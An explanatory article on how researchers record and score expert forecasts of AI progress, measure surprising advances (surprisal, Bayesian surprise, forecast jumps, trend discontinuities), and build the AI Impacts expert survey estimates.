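# Tracking expert expectations about AI progress and the rate of surprising advances

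## What is being tracked, and why surprise is counted

Researchers track expectations about artificial intelligence (AI) by asking people what AI systems will be able to do and when, then later comparing the answers with what happened. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting contests) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit, and the olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 out of 42 points, a gold-medal score (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves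 gold-medal standard*).

A capability that arrives earlier than expected leaves less time to prepare for it. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, gave this as a reason for her work in an interview with Davey (2017), in *Using History to Chart the Future of AI*. Some people also take a run of unexpected results as proof that AI is moving fast, and some assume that the results nobody expected will change society most. Testing either idea requires forecasts written down beforehand and a way of scoring them.

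### What a forecast contains

A probabilistic forecast spreads 100% of probability over the possible answers to a question. Suppose Ana forecasts how many of 100 test problems the best AI system will solve at the end of next year. Her distribution puts 5% on fewer than 40, 45% on 40 to 60, 45% on 60 to 85, and 5% on more than 85. Its median is 60, because she thinks a higher and a lower result equally likely, and her 90% interval runs from 40 to 85. A result of 70 would be above her median but well within that interval. Researchers can count an outcome as a surprise if somebody gave it a low probability in a forecast recorded beforehand. A result of 92 would qualify, because Ana gave only 5% to results above 85.

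Forecasts of dates work the same way, except that some probability must be set aside for dates after the last one offered, or for the event never happening. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from members of the public, shows the dates by which the total probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. For the question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots), the combined forecast of 15 people put those dates at 21 June 2025, 21 November 2025 and late August 2026. It left 7.1% for dates after the start of 2030.

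Few surveys ask for a whole curve. AI Impacts asks each researcher for three points, for instance the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each researcher's three points and average the curves.

For a group, "median" has another meaning, which is the middle answer when everyone's answers are ranked. The spread among people's answers is disagreement, while the spread within one person's distribution is uncertainty, and the two can differ a good deal. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports how likely experts thought it was that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. The most confident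 quarter gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave at most about 30%.

Some percentages in these surveys are not probabilities. The same panel predicted what share of its members would pick a "rapid progress" scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but changed the wording after readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a chance of winning.

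How well a forecast can be checked also depends on its question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains his answers on the Millennium problems, which were 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% reflects the prize rules more than AI's mathematical ability. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, does not recognise a solution until two years after publication, so almost nothing could qualify in time. A loosely worded question can instead leave the outcome unclear. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits the blogger's January prediction that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The blogger first decided that the prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous on a closer look.

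### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often things happen. About 90% of the events she gives a 90% chance should occur. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised, since one outcome in ten should fall outside her 90% intervals. If none ever does, the intervals are too wide. A single miss proves little, because an event given a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen even when 2.3% was the right probability. It takes a long series of resolved questions to tell whether such events happen too often.

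Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Somebody who knows that it rains on 30% of days and says "30%" every morning is calibrated and no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella. The Brier score takes account of both faults. For N yes-or-no questions it is

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On the olympiad question taken alone, 2.3% gives (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and 8.6% gives about 0.84, both very bad. Had no AI system reached gold, the two scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, a difference hardly worth noticing. Confident answers gain little when they are right and cost a lot when they are wrong.

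The formula also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If Ana believes an event has probability p but reports q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. For example, if p is 10%, her expected score is 0.09 when she reports 10% and 0.10 when she rounds down to zero.

For AI the difficulty is a lack of finished questions to score. By the time of the institute's report on the 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and many of those concerned climate technology or weapons. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, name the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. (Language models did most of the drafting of that RAND report, and the researchers directed and checked it.)

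### What the questions are about

Many questions concern a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which developers score their systems. One benchmark, called MATH, contains contest problems for strong high-school students. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, the best model solved about 7% of them when MATH was introduced in January 2021. Benchmarks make good forecasting questions because scores are numbers that different people can check. However, Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems come close to full marks. After that, scores no longer show further progress.

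The time horizon is an attempt at a measure with a longer range. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled human needs for each of a set of software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The hours refer to the human's working time, not the AI's running time. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record at 80% success was an hour and a half, the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was still below the forecast, with more than seven months left in the year for the record to rise.

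Other questions concern AI with general abilities. AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Grace and colleagues tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. HLMI also requires physical work, such as wiring a house, so forecast dates for HLMI and this kind of AGI are not interchangeable.

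### Who forecasts, and who keeps the records

"Expert" means different things in different studies. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in a leading AI venue in the previous year, and they warn that such people are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of several of the figures above, also includes other professions. It began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Profession seems to have made little difference to their answers. When the institute compared these groups on questions about AI progress, 32 of 408 comparisons (about 8%) showed a statistically significant difference, not far from the 5% expected by chance alone.

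LEAP includes 60 superforecasters. Philip Tetlock and his collaborators first used the term for the most accurate 2% of participants in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The company Good Judgment now certifies others based on its own contests. Superforecasters' records come mainly from geopolitical questions, so their skill at predicting elections and wars may or may not carry over to AI benchmarks. LEAP also surveys about 1,400 members of the public, largely people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies, and reweights their answers to match the US population.

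A handful of organisations do most of the tracking:

- AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, dates to 2016, 2022 and 2023. It puts the same questions to mostly different researchers each time.
- The Forecasting Research Institute held the 2022 tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and has run LEAP since June 2025, going back to the same people in monthly waves.
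- Metaculus keeps questions open for years and lets forecasters revise their answers at any time.
- AI Digest, working with the research organisation Epoch AI, collects forecasts of benchmark scores for the coming year.
- The AI Futures Project publishes its own members' estimates of when very advanced AI will arrive, with updates when they change their minds.

Machine-learning researchers rarely register predictions on their own initiative, as the blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out in 2023. It had looked for forecasts that researchers had made in advance about MATH and about MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. It found the views of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor who had organised a forecasting contest on both benchmarks, but nothing comparable from anyone else. What most of the field expected before the language models of 2022 and 2023 is therefore known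 mainly from surveys and what people remembered afterwards.

### Pace, expectation and gap

Talk of "surprising progress" mixes up three quantities. Pace is how much AI capability changes per year on a stated measure, whatever anyone expected. Expectation is what forecasters predicted in writing. The gap is the outcome minus the forecast. If a benchmark score rises by ten points every year and forecasters expect five, the gap is plus five. Once they expect ten, the gap is zero, although AI is improving as fast as before. If the rise then drops to six points while forecasters still expect ten, the gap is minus four, and they will be disappointed even though AI is still improving.

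Real forecasts for 2025 show the same separation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the starting score, the median forecast and the outcome for several benchmarks. The last two columns below are differences calculated from those figures.

| Benchmark (scores in %) | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0 | 40 | 40.7 | +38.7 | +0.7 |
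| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | +48.1 | +12.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35 | 62 | 82 | +47 | +20 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55.0 | 88 | 80.9 | +25.9 | −7.1 |

The FrontierMath score rose twentyfold, and the median forecast was within a point of the result. AI also improved on SWE-bench Verified but scored lower than people expected. Scores on OSWorld and Cybench rose by almost the same amount, but the gap between forecast and result was much larger on one than on the other. The size of an increase depends on the baseline. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%, and measured from those scores, the increases shrink to about 17 and 9 points. The gaps between forecast and result stay the same. A point on one benchmark also isn't worth the same as a point on another, so pace always needs a stated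 measure.

Expectations can also catch up. In July 2022, after his contest's forecasters had badly underestimated scores on both MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt recorded his own distributions for June 2023. Neither result surprised him. The MATH score landed at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU score landed at his 66th, as he reported in *AI forecasting two years in*.

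Once the three quantities are separated, we can ask how large the gaps have been, in which direction they ran, and whose forecasts they were measured against. A separate question is whether frequent gaps reflect fast progress or only forecasters who are slow to revise their predictions. Forecasting scores also don't measure effects on society, so we need other evidence to tell whether the surprising advances were also the consequential ones.

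## What makes an advance surprising, and how surprise is measured

Researchers have no agreed definition of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions from neuroscience and psychology. Its example is a person who expects a warm morning because of the weather forecast, then opens the curtains and sees fresh snow. Some definitions measure her surprise by how wrong her prediction was, and others by how much less she now trusts the forecast.

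People who follow AI use five kinds of measure:

- what people report feeling afterwards
- where the outcome falls in an earlier forecast
- how improbable the outcome was, or how far it changed somebody's beliefs
- how sharply a running forecast jumps
- how far a result departs from the past trend

These measures of surprise often disagree, as Ana's forecast for the 100 test problems shows. She gave a 5% chance to scores below 40 and a 5% chance to scores above 85. Suppose the record was 35 when she made the forecast and had been rising by 10 points a year. Suppose also that a year later a new system solves 92 problems.

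### Impressions reported afterwards

Asking people whether a known result surprised them is the easiest way to measure surprise, but people misremember what they expected, usually in the direction of what happened. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested it on Israeli students around US President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before a trip, the students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Afterwards, the researchers asked them without warning to recall those probabilities and to say which events they thought had happened.

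About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers, a student who had given an event 20%, and later believed it had happened, remembered giving it about 61%. The effect was weaker for events that students believed had not happened, and could have been due to chance. Judging by the probabilities they recalled, the students had seldom been very surprised.

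Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, again found hindsight bias, both in people's memory of their own judgments and in comparisons between people who knew an outcome and people who did not. Participants in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* also recalled their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but they rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them than before. Because impressions can shift in either direction, adding a fixed amount of surprise to the impressions people report cannot correct them.

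Reported surprise is somewhat related to earlier confidence. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* (Moore and Schatz, 2020), online participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs. On average, they were 66% confident of being within ten pounds, and they were right 36% of the time. When they were wrong, those who had been more confident reported more surprise. In a second study, participants also gave intervals, and this relation almost vanished when confidence was measured by interval width. Reported surprise also had no detectable effect on how confident people were about their next guess. Many AI forecasts are given as intervals, and these findings suggest that a forecaster's feeling of surprise is a poor guide to whether the outcome fell outside her interval.

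*Hindsight bias* quotes the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who wrote in 1982 that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them test their beliefs too weakly, and so find little reason to change them. If Ana makes the same error as most of the students, she may remember giving scores above 85 a 20% chance, and think of 92 as a good result but not a very surprising one. Whether the result was a surprise depends on the 5% she wrote down, not on the chance she remembers.

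### Where the outcome falls in the forecast

Anyone with a written forecast can look up the outcome's percentile, which is the probability the forecaster gave to lower values. Suppose Ana spread her top 5% evenly over the 15 scores from 86 to 100, giving each a third of a percent. That puts 97% on scores below 92, so a result of 92 is at her 97th percentile. Steinhardt's 41st and 66th percentiles for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks are the same measure.

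A percentile also shows whether a result was better or worse than expected. A result at the 97th percentile was better than Ana expected, and one at the 3rd would have been worse. Signed surprise includes this direction. It is positive when AI does better than forecast or reaches a milestone earlier, and negative when it does worse or reaches the milestone later.

How surprising a result is depends on the forecaster's uncertainty as well as the size of the gap. Suppose Ben has the same median as Ana, 60, but his 90% interval runs only from 55 to 65. A score of 70 would surprise Ben but not Ana, although both medians were 10 points too low. Many published forecasts give only a median, so we can calculate the gap but not the percentile, and we can't tell whether the forecaster thought the outcome unlikely.

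Percentiles can also be used to calculate how many surprises to expect. With 40 questions, a calibrated forecaster should see about four results outside her 90% intervals. Twelve would suggest that her intervals were too narrow, though AI questions rarely resolve independently. One unusually good model can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks in the same month, and the resulting surprises are closer to one surprise than to twelve separate ones.

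Forecasts of dates raise a different difficulty, because a late event has no percentile in the forecast until it happens, and it may never happen. If a forecaster gave a 95% chance that an event would happen before a certain date and it still hasn't happened by then, she should record a surprise on that date. Anyone who only assesses events after they happen will miss these surprises.

### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

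Surprisal, also known as Shannon surprise, turns the probability of an outcome into an amount:

S = −log₂ p

Surprisal is measured in bits. An outcome with a 50% chance has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a 25% chance has 2, and one with a 5% chance has 4.3. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. When it happened, the surprisal was 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the specialists. The surprisals of independent events can be added together. Surprisal has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens has infinite surprisal, although their Brier score on that question is 1, hardly worse than the 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3%. Some researchers instead use one minus the outcome's probability. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that this measure always ranks outcomes in the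 same order as surprisal, so the choice matters only when somebody adds or averages the amounts.

Surprisal depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. "Above 85" carries 4.3 bits for Ana, but "exactly 92" carries 8.2. If she spread a 45% probability evenly over the 25 scores from 61 to 85, then "exactly 70" carries 5.8 bits, more than "above 85", even though 70 is an unremarkable result. To compare surprisals across questions, one has to choose outcomes of similar breadth beforehand. Surprisal also doesn't show whether a result was higher or lower than expected, since "below 40" carries 4.3 bits for Ana, the same as "above 85".

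An improbable result may also teach the observer nothing. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, give the example of a screen showing a shower of randomly coloured pixels. The picture keeps changing unpredictably, but viewers soon stop finding it surprising. Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation changes the observer's beliefs. She begins with a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M about how the world works. After seeing the data D, she updates it to P(M|D) by Bayes' theorem, and her surprise is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

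S(D) = Σ P(M|D) × log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)]

The sum runs over all her hypotheses. It is zero if her beliefs don't change, and the unit, which Itti and Baldi call a "wow", corresponds to a doubling of the probability of one hypothesis. They proposed the measure as a general definition, for observers from single neurons to engineered systems, and tested it on where people look. When eight people watched video clips, 72% of their gaze shifts went to places with above-average surprise. This result supports the measure as an account of visual attention, but it doesn't show that the measure also describes how people react to AI news.

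Suppose Ana's forecast rests on two hypotheses. She gives 80% to steady progress, under which a score above 85 has a 1.25% chance, and 20% to fast progress, under which it has a 20% chance. Together they make up her 5%, since 0.8 × 1.25% is 1% and 0.2 × 20% is 4%. Four-fifths of that 5% comes from the fast hypothesis, so after the result her probability for fast progress rises from 20% to 80%. Her Bayesian surprise is

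0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits

Now suppose Ana had thought a score above 85 was possible only if the answers leaked into a system's training data, and had given such a score a 5% chance under either hypothesis. The surprisal is still 4.3 bits, but the result doesn't change how likely she thinks each hypothesis is, so her Bayesian surprise is zero. Itti and Baldi make the same point about outliers, which produce almost no Bayesian surprise when every hypothesis makes them equally unlikely.

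For questions about AI, Bayesian surprise arguably comes closest to measuring what people want to know, which is whether a result should change their view of what comes next. It is hard to calculate in practice because forecasters seldom write down their hypotheses, let alone the probability of each possible result under each one.

### A jump in a running forecast

Forecasting sites record how beliefs change, because people can revise their answers while a question is open. Tamay's Metaculus question *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* uses this record to measure surprise. It is based on forecasts for another Metaculus question, about whether machines will match human experts on a test covering physics, mathematics and computer science. AI progress counts as surprising if the odds of a positive answer at least triple within any two-month period before the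 question closes. The odds must rise this much in both the community prediction, which combines users' answers, and the Metaculus prediction, which the site calculates separately. *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?*, a play-money market on the same question, reproduces this rule.

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). Tripling the odds turns a probability p into 3p/(1 + 2p). A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5, and tripling them to 4.5 gives 81.8%. A forecast of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, and tripling them to 3 to 99 gives 2.9%. Both changes count equally under the rule, although the first is almost 22 percentage points and the second is less than two.

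There is good reason to treat a forecast change from 60% and one from 1% alike if both triple the odds, because both then reflect evidence of the same strength. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. The two changes differ widely on other measures. Bayesian surprise, applied to the yes-or-no question itself, is 0.16 bits for the change from 60% and 0.018 bits for the change from 1%, about a ninth as much.

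The two are also not equally rare. A calibrated forecast of 60% has at most a 73% chance of later reaching 81.8%. If it got there more often, and the event then happened in 81.8% of those cases, the event would happen more than 60% of the time overall. By the same reasoning, a forecast of 1% has at most a 34% chance of reaching 2.9%. A forecast that is already at 95% only has to rise to 98.3% to triple its odds, and forecasters may make such a move merely because the event is about to happen.

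In late 2024, after 526 people had forecast on Tamay's question, their median probability that such a jump would occur was 80%. It is consistent to expect a surprise without knowing when it will come or what it will be. The rule also covers every two-month window over several years, so the odds have many chances to triple. But it counts only increases. If forecasters cut their forecast from 81.8% to 60%, that would be equally strong evidence but would not count.

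How much a running forecast jumps depends partly on how suddenly the news arrives. Suppose Ana also keeps a running forecast of whether any system will solve at least 95 of the benchmark's problems within three years. She gives this a 50% chance if progress is steady and a 90% chance if it is fast, which averages to 58% when weighted by how likely she thinks each pace is. When the new system solves 92, her forecast rises to 82%. Her odds have grown by a factor of 3.3, which meets the rule's threshold of a tripling within two months. If the record had instead risen to 92 gradually, she could have moved from 58% to 82% in small steps, without her odds tripling in any two-month period.

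### Discontinuities in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts measured jumps in technology without using anybody's forecast. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study that its researchers expanded until 2020, compares each new record with an extrapolation of the earlier trend. For a trend that rises in a straight line, the size of a discontinuity in years is

D = (y₁ − y₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀)

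where y₀ and y₁ are the old and new records, t₀ and t₁ are their dates, and r is the past rate of progress per year. If the last record was 600 units five years ago, progress had been two units a year, and the new record is 800, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. Many trends are too sparse or noisy to extrapolate with confidence, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear departure from an established trend. Those that were, the study calls robust.

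To find jumps in progress, the researchers gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes and offering bounties, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports bounties of $50 to $500 for a strong historical example. The researchers then chose measures for which they could find data, ending up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship sizes to the temperatures at which materials become superconducting.

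The researchers found 88 substantial discontinuities in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these discontinuities, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced all 14, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. At least one large, robust discontinuity appeared in 32% of the trends. The researchers treat this as an upper limit on how common such discontinuities are in general, because they picked trends that seemed likely to contain them.

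How far ahead of trend an advance appears can depend heavily on the curve fitted to past progress. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing steadily or exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that warships had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve, on which the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

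A discontinuity is not always a surprise. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, could send a weapon across the Atlantic so quickly that it was about 500 years ahead of the trend in speed. Such missiles have to be very fast to travel that far at all, and rockets had been gaining speed faster than aircraft. Grace argues that someone watching both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. An advance can also be important without being a discontinuity. AlexNet, which made important progress in image recognition in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in its competition, although that trend covered only two years. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped ahead of their trend by ten years or more.

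Discontinuities seem to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of these a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a large jump is a sign that further fast progress may follow, while an advance that only surprised forecasters is not necessarily such a sign.

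For Ana's benchmark, the rise from 35 to 92 is 57 points, or 5.7 years of progress at 10 points a year. One year has passed, so the discontinuity is 4.7 years, well short of ten. Even a perfect score of 100 would have given only 5.5 years. If the record had been rising by two points a year, the same result would have been a discontinuity of 27.5 years.

### Where the measures disagree

The table compares three versions of Ana's year. In the first, the new system scores 92 legitimately. In the second, it scores 92 because the answers leaked, which Ana had thought equally likely whether progress was steady or fast. In the third, progress almost stalls and the best score is 38. In this example, Ana had given a score below 40 a 6% chance if progress was steady and a 1% chance if it was fast, which again makes 5% overall. In each version, she later remembers having given the extreme score a 20%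 chance.

| Measure | 92, earned | 92, leaked answers | 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance Ana remembers giving | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Percentile in her forecast | 97th | 97th | 3rd |
| Surprisal (above 85, or below 40) | 4.3 bits | 4.3 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Bayesian surprise | 1.2 bits | 0 | 0.16 bits |
| Running forecast, from 58% | 82% (odds × 3.3) | 58% (no change) | 52% (odds × 0.8) |
| Discontinuity | 4.7 years | 4.7 years | none |

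All three results are surprises by percentile and surprisal, but only the earned 92 is a surprise by the odds rule, and none is by AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Ana would report at most mild surprise at each. The near-stall is as improbable as the high scores, but it changes her beliefs much less because she already leaned towards steady progress. It also can't be a surprise under the odds rule or a discontinuity, because both are defined only for advances.

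### A real tally of surprises

The same problems appear in an actual count of surprises, the 2022 Metaculus contest essay *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* It began with a tweet by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, about problems that used to be very hard for AI. The essayist looked up what Metaculus users had forecast about the problems in the tweet and some others, then judged whether progress in each of nine fields was a surprise. StarCraft and programming were surprises, image generation was "kinda" one, and protein folding, poker and a language test called the Winograd schemas were not. The other three were still open.

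The clearest case is from January 2019, when AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, beat a professional player. Metaculus users had expected such a win to be 18 months away before the competition began, and still six months away when it happened. The gap had already shrunk by two-thirds before the win, so measuring the surprise only on the day itself would miss most of it. Both figures are central estimates, so they show that the win came earlier than expected but not how unlikely an early win had seemed. We therefore can't tell whether it was a surprise when measured by percentile.

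A second StarCraft question, about AI dominating the game, showed the opposite pattern. Its predicted date always seemed to be about seven months away. Each month without a result put progress slightly further behind the forecast, but never by enough in one month to stand out. Over several years, these small delays add up to a large forecasting error, which a count of sudden surprises would leave out.

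The verdicts of "no" don't mean that forecasters saw the advances coming. On protein folding, users set the threshold for a breakthrough at 90 on a standard accuracy score after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had come close to it. The essayist admits that by then they could no longer be surprised. In 2016 the site had a short-deadline question on poker with three or more players. It closed near 50%, where either answer carries only about 1 bit of surprise, and resolved as "no". The breakthrough came two years later, when no forecast was open. The competition that was supposed to settle the Winograd schemas question never took place.

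Programming was a "yes" because users expected AI to write code fairly soon, and it did so even sooner. However, the essayist noted that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing system, rarely produced code that worked as intended on non-trivial problems. Whether forecasters had been surprised therefore depended on how much a system had to do to count as able to program.

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must complete a long and precise sequence of actions before scoring any points, which made the game very hard for AI systems to learn. Users expected an AI system to master it, but the predicted date had passed two and a half years earlier. The best system narrowly failed to search all the rooms, as the question required, and it needed 1.2 billion frames of play, 24 times the question's limit. Progress was surprisingly slow, but the tally lists the game as "Don't Know Yet, but probably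 not" because the essayist was asking whether AI advances would come surprisingly early.

The essayist acknowledged that many of the questions fitted the milestones badly, and that nobody had set a threshold for surprise or registered the definitions in advance. For image generation, the essayist treated a predicted date that moved closer as a sign of surprise, and called this extremely simplistic. The essayist also warned readers not to count the verdicts and conclude that forecasters are surprised a third of the time, noting that a well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress, and that the tally had not tracked the slow cases systematically. The essayist did conclude that surprise is possible, so very powerful AI might also catch people off guard. The StarCraft result supports that conclusion, but showing that surprise is possible does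 not establish how often it happens.

A usable count of surprises requires forecasts that people recorded before the outcome was known, with probabilities and not just a best guess. Whoever counts must also set the questions and the threshold for surprise beforehand, and must count surprises in both directions, including predicted events that fail to happen. Suppose there are 100 questions, and a surprise is any outcome below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the forecast. Calibrated forecasters would on average have about five surprises from slow progress and five from fast progress. If there were 15 of each, the forecasters were overconfident but not biased towards faster or slower progress. If there were five slow surprises and 25 fast ones, they underestimated the pace of AI progress.

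## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled computer scientists about human-level machines in the early 1970s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts' survey, ESPAI, can show whether expectations are changing, which a single poll can't, because researchers were asked almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2016, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. In the 2024 survey, that date was 2042.

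The reliability of this 19-year shift depends on how AI Impacts combines thousands of answers into a single year, how much the wording of the questions affects the answers, and who responds.

### From a mailing list to a date

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded. The team offered each respondent $50, after finding in a pilot that people replied much more often when paid.

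To keep the questionnaire short, the survey software gives each person a random selection of questions, so only 1,714 of the 2,778 contributed to the HLMI date. Respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and they see the question in one of two forms:

- **Fixed probabilities:** in how many years will the chance of HLMI reach 10%, 50% and 90%?
- **Fixed years:** how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years?

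Each respondent is randomly assigned one form and keeps it throughout the survey. For other milestones, the longest period is 50 years. The 40-year period was a mistake in the first survey, and AI Impacts has kept it so that the waves remain comparable.

Suppose Mira gets fixed probabilities and answers 5, 20 and 50 years. The gamma curve that AI Impacts fits to her three points starts at zero today, rises, and levels off towards 100%:

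F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here F(t) is the chance that HLMI arrives within t years, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. Because only k and θ can be adjusted, the curve usually can't pass through all three points exactly. For Mira, k = 1.5 and θ = 16.5 years give a close fit, with 10.5% at 5 years, 51% at 20 and 89% at 50. The curve crosses 50% after 19.5 years.

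Tom is asked for probabilities at fixed times, 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and answers 5%, 20% and 50%. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 24 years gives about 7%, 20% and 50% at those times, and its median is just over 40 years.

The next step is to average the curves year by year. After 20 years, Mira's curve is at 51% and Tom's is at 20%, so the average is about 36%. After a little over 28 years, the curves are at 67% and 33%, and the average reaches 50%. If Mira and Tom had been the only respondents in 2023, the published date would have been 2051.

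Adding a third respondent, Olga, who gives HLMI practically no chance this century, moves the date from 2051 to about 2073, although neither Mira nor Tom has changed their mind. The average of the three curves reaches 50% only after about 50 years, when Mira's probability (89%) and Tom's (61%) add up to 150%. If AI Impacts instead took the median of the three people's own 50% dates, it would get Tom's, around 2063. Real respondents sometimes write "never", which Grace and colleagues enter as 100 million years, so these answers push the date later in much the same way as Olga's.

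"50% by 2047" therefore means that the average probability reaches 50% in 2047. It doesn't mean that half the respondents expect HLMI by then.

Before analyzing the 2023 survey, the team removed answers from 196 people who gave AI a lower probability of reaching a milestone by a later date than by an earlier one. This is impossible because a milestone, once reached, stays reached. When someone entered "2033" instead of a number of years, the team converted it to 10.

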